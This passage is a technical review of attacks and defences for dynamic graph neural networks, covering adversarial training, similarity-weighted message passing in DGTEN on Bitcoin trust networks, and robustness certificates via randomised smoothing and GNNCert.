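As the number of nodes grew, DG-Mamba's training time per epoch on Yelp was up to 71% shorter than RDGSL's, and it used up to 46% less GPU memory. As the sequence grew, its training time per epoch was up to 38% shorter than DGIB-Cat's, and it used up to 29% less memory. Beyond 6.5 times the original sequence length, RDGSL and DGIB-Cat ran out of memory on a 40 GB GPU, while DG-Mamba continued to run.

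### Training on attacks and weighing neighbours by similarity

Another defence trains the model on attacked examples instead of repairing the graph. *Adversarial Attack and Defense on Discrete Time Dynamic Graphs* (IEEE journal, 2024) develops a gradient-based attack on snapshot models, designed to hide its edits within the graph's natural evolution, and uses the same idea for adversarial training. On two data sets, the adversarially trained model did about as well as an ordinary one on clean graphs and significantly better on attacked ones. Because the defence is based on this attack, a different kind of attack would be a harder test.

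Usman and Lee (2025), in *DGTEN*, go back to correcting edges, but for a different task. Their model predicts whether one Bitcoin trader's rating of another will express trust or distrust, not whether a rating will occur. Before each round of message passing, it compares a node's vector $a$ with each neighbour's vector $b$:

$$S^{\cos} = 1 + \frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}, \qquad S^{\mathrm{jac}} = \frac{\sum_l \min(a_l,b_l)}{\sum_l \max(a_l,b_l)}$$

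The cosine score compares the directions of the vectors, and the Jaccard score measures how far their features overlap. The model sets a score to zero if it falls below a threshold, then combines the two:

$$\tilde S = \frac{(S^{\cos})^2 + (S^{\mathrm{jac}})^2}{S^{\cos} + S^{\mathrm{jac}}}$$

This formula favours the larger score. A neighbour with scores of 1.6 and 0.3 gets a weight of 1.39 before normalisation. If its cosine score falls below the threshold, the neighbour still gets 0.3, so a suspicious edge is removed only if it fails both tests.

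About 90% of the ratings in one network and 94% in the other express trust, so a model that always predicts trust would look accurate. Usman and Lee therefore emphasise the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{TP\cdot TN - FP\cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

$TP$ and $TN$ count the correct predictions of distrust and trust, and $FP$ and $FN$ count the wrong ones. The coefficient is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for guessing. Suppose 100 of 1,000 ratings express distrust, and a model correctly identifies 40 of them but also labels 30 trust ratings as distrust. Its accuracy is 91%, barely above the 90% it would get by always predicting trust, but its MCC is 0.43.

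In an on-off attack, dishonest users alternate between bad and good behaviour to preserve their reputation. Usman and Lee simulate this by choosing 10% of well-regarded traders in one snapshot and giving each as many false distrust ratings as the trader has links. They add no false ratings in the next snapshot.

According to the abstract, DGTEN beat the best earlier model, *TrustGuard* (2023), by up to 10.23% in MCC under on-off attacks. The detailed results for the larger network, Bitcoin-OTC, give relative gains under attack of about 11.2% when predicting one snapshot ahead and 10.2% for three, but DGTEN already led by 12.3% and 9.7% on clean data. On the smaller network, its one-step lead shrank from 11.9% on clean data to 4.5% under attack. DGTEN is more accurate than TrustGuard, but these results aren't evidence that it resists attacks better.

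Comparisons within DGTEN are more informative. Turning on the similarity weights raised its MCC under attack by up to 8.3%. However, the simulated attackers are the nodes farthest from their victims, which probably makes them dissimilar and easy to detect with similarity weights. Usman and Lee themselves warn that attackers can evade fixed similarity thresholds by imitating similar users, yet DGTEN's thresholds are also fixed after tuning.

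### What a certificate would add

All these defences have been tested only against particular attacks, so a better attack could overturn the results. A robustness certificate, by contrast, is a proof that no change within a given budget alters a prediction.

Sälzer and Beddar-Wiesing (2023), in *Time-Aware Robustness of Temporal Graph Neural Networks for Link Prediction*, gave a definition for dynamic graphs at the TIME 2023 symposium. A history consists of a starting graph $G$ and a set $O$ of timestamped events. The budget has two parts: $O_1$, the events the attacker may delete, and $O_2$, those the attacker may add. The model $N$ is robust for nodes $u$ and $v$ at time $t$ if

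$$N\big((G,O),(u,v),t\big) = N\big((G,(O\setminus O_1)\cup O_2),(u,v),t\big).$$

As written, the equation compares the original history with a single altered one, in which the attacker makes every permitted change. A certificate would need the equation to hold for every subset of those changes. With 20 possible deletions and 20 possible additions, there are about a trillion such histories.

Because the events have timestamps, a certificate can cover one period and not another. In the earlier example of Ana and Dev, flipping any one of the six pairs in week 1 leaves the link probability at 0.58 or higher, so the prediction is certified against one flip in that week. It is not certified for week 2, because deleting that week's contact between Cleo and Dev lowers the probability to 0.46.

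Checking every case is possible only in tiny examples, and Sälzer and Beddar-Wiesing think an exact and efficient method is unlikely for real models. They propose incomplete methods, which would probably have to be designed for each model, or probabilistic certificates, which can work with any model. Their short paper contains no algorithm or experiments.

Randomised smoothing is the usual way to get a probabilistic certificate. It runs a model on thousands of randomly altered copies of the graph and takes a majority vote. Suppose the noise deletes each link with probability 0.8. If an attacker deletes one link, four fifths of the copies would have lacked it anyway, so the vote can shift only so far. An answer with a share $p$ of the votes keeps at least

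$$1 - \frac{1-p}{0.8^k}$$

after any $k$ deletions. With 95% of the votes it keeps its majority after any ten deletions, but surviving 20 takes more than 99.4%. *Certified Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Structural Perturbation* (2020), an early application to graphs, points out that the method works with any classifier and scales to large networks.

Smoothing reduces accuracy, particularly when the certificate has to cover added links, because the noise must then add links as well. Citeseer, a citation network, has 2,110 nodes and 3,757 links. Adding each missing link with probability 0.2 creates about 445,000 false ones. In *AuditVotes*, Lai, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found that an existing smoothing method classified only 14.7% of Citeseer's nodes correctly at this noise level, less than the 16.7% expected from random guessing among six classes.

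Lai and colleagues repair each noisy copy before passing it to the model, by removing links between nodes with dissimilar features and adding links between similar ones. They also discard low-confidence votes. With both steps, the smoothed model classified 72.6% of nodes correctly, all of them certified against any 20 added links. But the repair relies entirely on node features, and they acknowledge that it helps less when these are missing or uninformative. On networks such as Radoslaw and UCI, whose features are random placeholders, it would have no meaningful features to compare.

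*AuditVotes* certifies node labels on static graphs, but a literature search found no certificate for dynamic link prediction. The nearest result was *Robust Knowledge Graph Embedding via Denoising* (2025), which applies smoothing with Gaussian noise to static networks of facts. This smoothing certifies robustness to small numerical changes, not to added or deleted links.

GNNCert, one of the methods Lai and colleagues build on, might be adapted to dynamic graphs. It assigns each pair of nodes to one of, say, 15 groups, and the model makes one prediction from each group's links, which counts as one vote. In a dynamic graph, all contacts between the same two people could go into the same group, whatever their date. An attacker who rewrote the whole history of four pairs could then change at most four votes, which is not enough to overturn a 12 to 3 majority. But each vote would draw on only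 a fifteenth of the pairs. The prediction for Ana and Dev depends on both the Ana–Cleo and the Cleo–Dev contacts, and with random assignment these would fall into different groups 14 times out of 15.
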